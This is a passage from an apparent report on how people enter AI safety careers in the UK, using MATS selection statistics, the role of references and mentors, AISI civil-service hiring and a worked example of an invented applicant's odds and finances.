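A fellowship with 2,200 applicants has to assess most of them without knowing them, and that can widen the field. In summer 2026 MATS let through 14 people whose overall scores were too low but who had come in the top tenth on a coding test. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through in the normal way. The test therefore found five people whom the main scoring would have rejected, although the numbers are tiny and coding scores have been a poor guide to how fellows later perform.

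Competition narrows the field when some applicants arrive with a head start. Suppose half of them have had a summer with a mentor or the use of expensive computers, and this adds three points to their scores on a test where scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten. If the fellowship takes a third of applicants, the half with the head start gets 58% of the places. If it takes 5.7%, they get 65%, because the same three points matter more when the cut-off is higher.

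Access to a mentor certainly helped one group of MATS's summer 2026 applicants. Fourteen people who had already trained with Neel Nanda scored below the cut-off, and mentors ranked eight of them. They ranked none of the 892 other experimental-track applicants who scored below the cut-off and received no special treatment. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because mentors hardly looked at the 892, and Nanda chooses his fellows through a separate process in which he has seen their work. He may have better information about them than their scores provide. Still, applicants without such a mentor had nobody to correct their score if it was wrong.

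References show the same pattern more broadly. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. The 250 applicants with such a referee made up about 11% of the total but took 26% of the ranked places. Some of this gap must reflect experience, since people who have worked in the field tend to have both the referee and the skills.

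Having such a referee predicts much less about how well people do once they are in. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from the previous intake. Mentors gave the 32 with a referee from an AI safety organisation an average mark of 7.65 out of 10, and the others 7.31. Once the analysts took account of the reviewers' scores, the type of referee did not help predict mentors' marks. Because the sample included only people who had got in, the comparison understates what a reference might reveal about applicants in general, but it does not support giving references more weight. MATS's analysts nevertheless recommended showing references to mentors more prominently.

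Employers rely on references even more. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees said they were short of senior people to supervise juniors, so they could hire only people who needed little help. For them, the best evidence of this was having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave ordinary academic references little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

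A fellowship can therefore give someone without contacts in the field what friends in Cambridge used to provide, a person in the field who has watched them work for three months, but only if they are admitted. The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, so people finishing fellowships may soon find fewer jobs than the Oxford and Cambridge students did before them.

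### Government posts and doctorates

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition, with exceptions that include some short appointments. Government departments therefore normally have to advertise posts and judge all applicants by the same standard, whereas a charity can hire someone its director already knows without considering anyone else. On paper, this makes AISI the most open employer in the field.

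Open competitions can admit only people who hear about them and can show the right experience. AISI has close links with the programmes described above. BlueDot Impact's *First ops bootcamp lessons* names AISI as one of the main employers that its course for operations staff promoted, and counts jobs won there as a mark of the course's success. An AISI employee gave a careers talk to ARENA's January participants. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists AISI among the organisations whose researchers would work with fellows, and LASR Labs lists it first among its alumni's employers. Some candidates will therefore know what AISI wants, and may already have worked with its staff, before a post appears, though this breaks no rules. Judging how much it matters would require comparing the share of AISI's recruits who had been through one of these programmes with the share of its applicants who had.

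The civil service also has an entry route that does select by class. In 2025 the Cabinet Office announced that its main undergraduate internship scheme would take only students from lower socio-economic backgrounds, judged by their parents' jobs. The scheme covers government in general, so it would bring few people directly into AI work, but Burnikell reached AISI from an internship of this kind.

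Doctorates at universities outside Oxford, Cambridge and London are a slower route. The government's research funder, UKRI, supports York's SAINTS centre. UKRI set its minimum doctoral stipend at £20,780 for 2025–26, or about £400 a week. That is less than half the rate at LASR Labs, but it lasts for years rather than 13 weeks, which suits somebody who can't risk a gap between short posts. Employers in the field may undervalue a York doctorate if they discount references from professors they have never met.

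### The same applicant on each route

An invented applicant, aged 25, has a physics degree from Hull, a job testing software, no savings and no friends in AI safety. In 2021 CEA was not paying an organiser at Hull, and her best hope was a place on the Cambridge online course, then a conference, an introduction and a six-month grant. She would also have needed £3,600 in reserve in case a second grant didn't come.

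Now she can take a BlueDot course in the evenings, and if BlueDot turns her down she can try again the next month. ARENA, the next step, would house her, but she would need five weeks off work, or four if she skipped the optional first week. British employees are entitled to 5.6 weeks' paid leave a year including public holidays, so she could just about attend if her employer agreed and she took no other holiday. Or she could study ARENA's exercises at home. Participants in May guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks, or about 360 hours. Working ten hours a week, she would need eight or nine months.

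She would have to resign from her job to join LASR Labs. If London cost her £2,000 a month, she would finish the 13 weeks with about £5,000 of her £11,000 left, enough to cover the £3,600 gap that ruled out the old route. MATS would leave her with more, because its winter 2027 round offers fellows $19,200 plus free housing, food and travel. An AISI job would pay her from the first month, but she would be competing with people who had already finished these fellowships.

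So money is much less of an obstacle than it was, provided she gets in. Mentors ranked 7.2% of MATS applicants without a referee in AI safety, and two-thirds of those they ranked got offers, so her chance there is a bit under 5%, and lower if the scoring treats physics as a distant field. If she made five applications to various programmes with a 5% chance each, and the results were independent, she would have a 23% chance of at least one place. The true figure is lower because each set of selectors would see the same gaps.

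A rejected applicant might improve with practice. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some of that difference arises because people who came close are keener to try again, but applying is free and takes only a few hours, and MATS doesn't hold an earlier rejection against anyone.

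Her references will be harder to improve. MATS asks for two on its first form, and hers would come from a physics lecturer and her manager at the software company. Mentors ranked 9.7% of applicants with a referee from a science department outside AI, and 4.4% of those with a referee from a company outside the AI industry, the lowest rate for any kind of referee.
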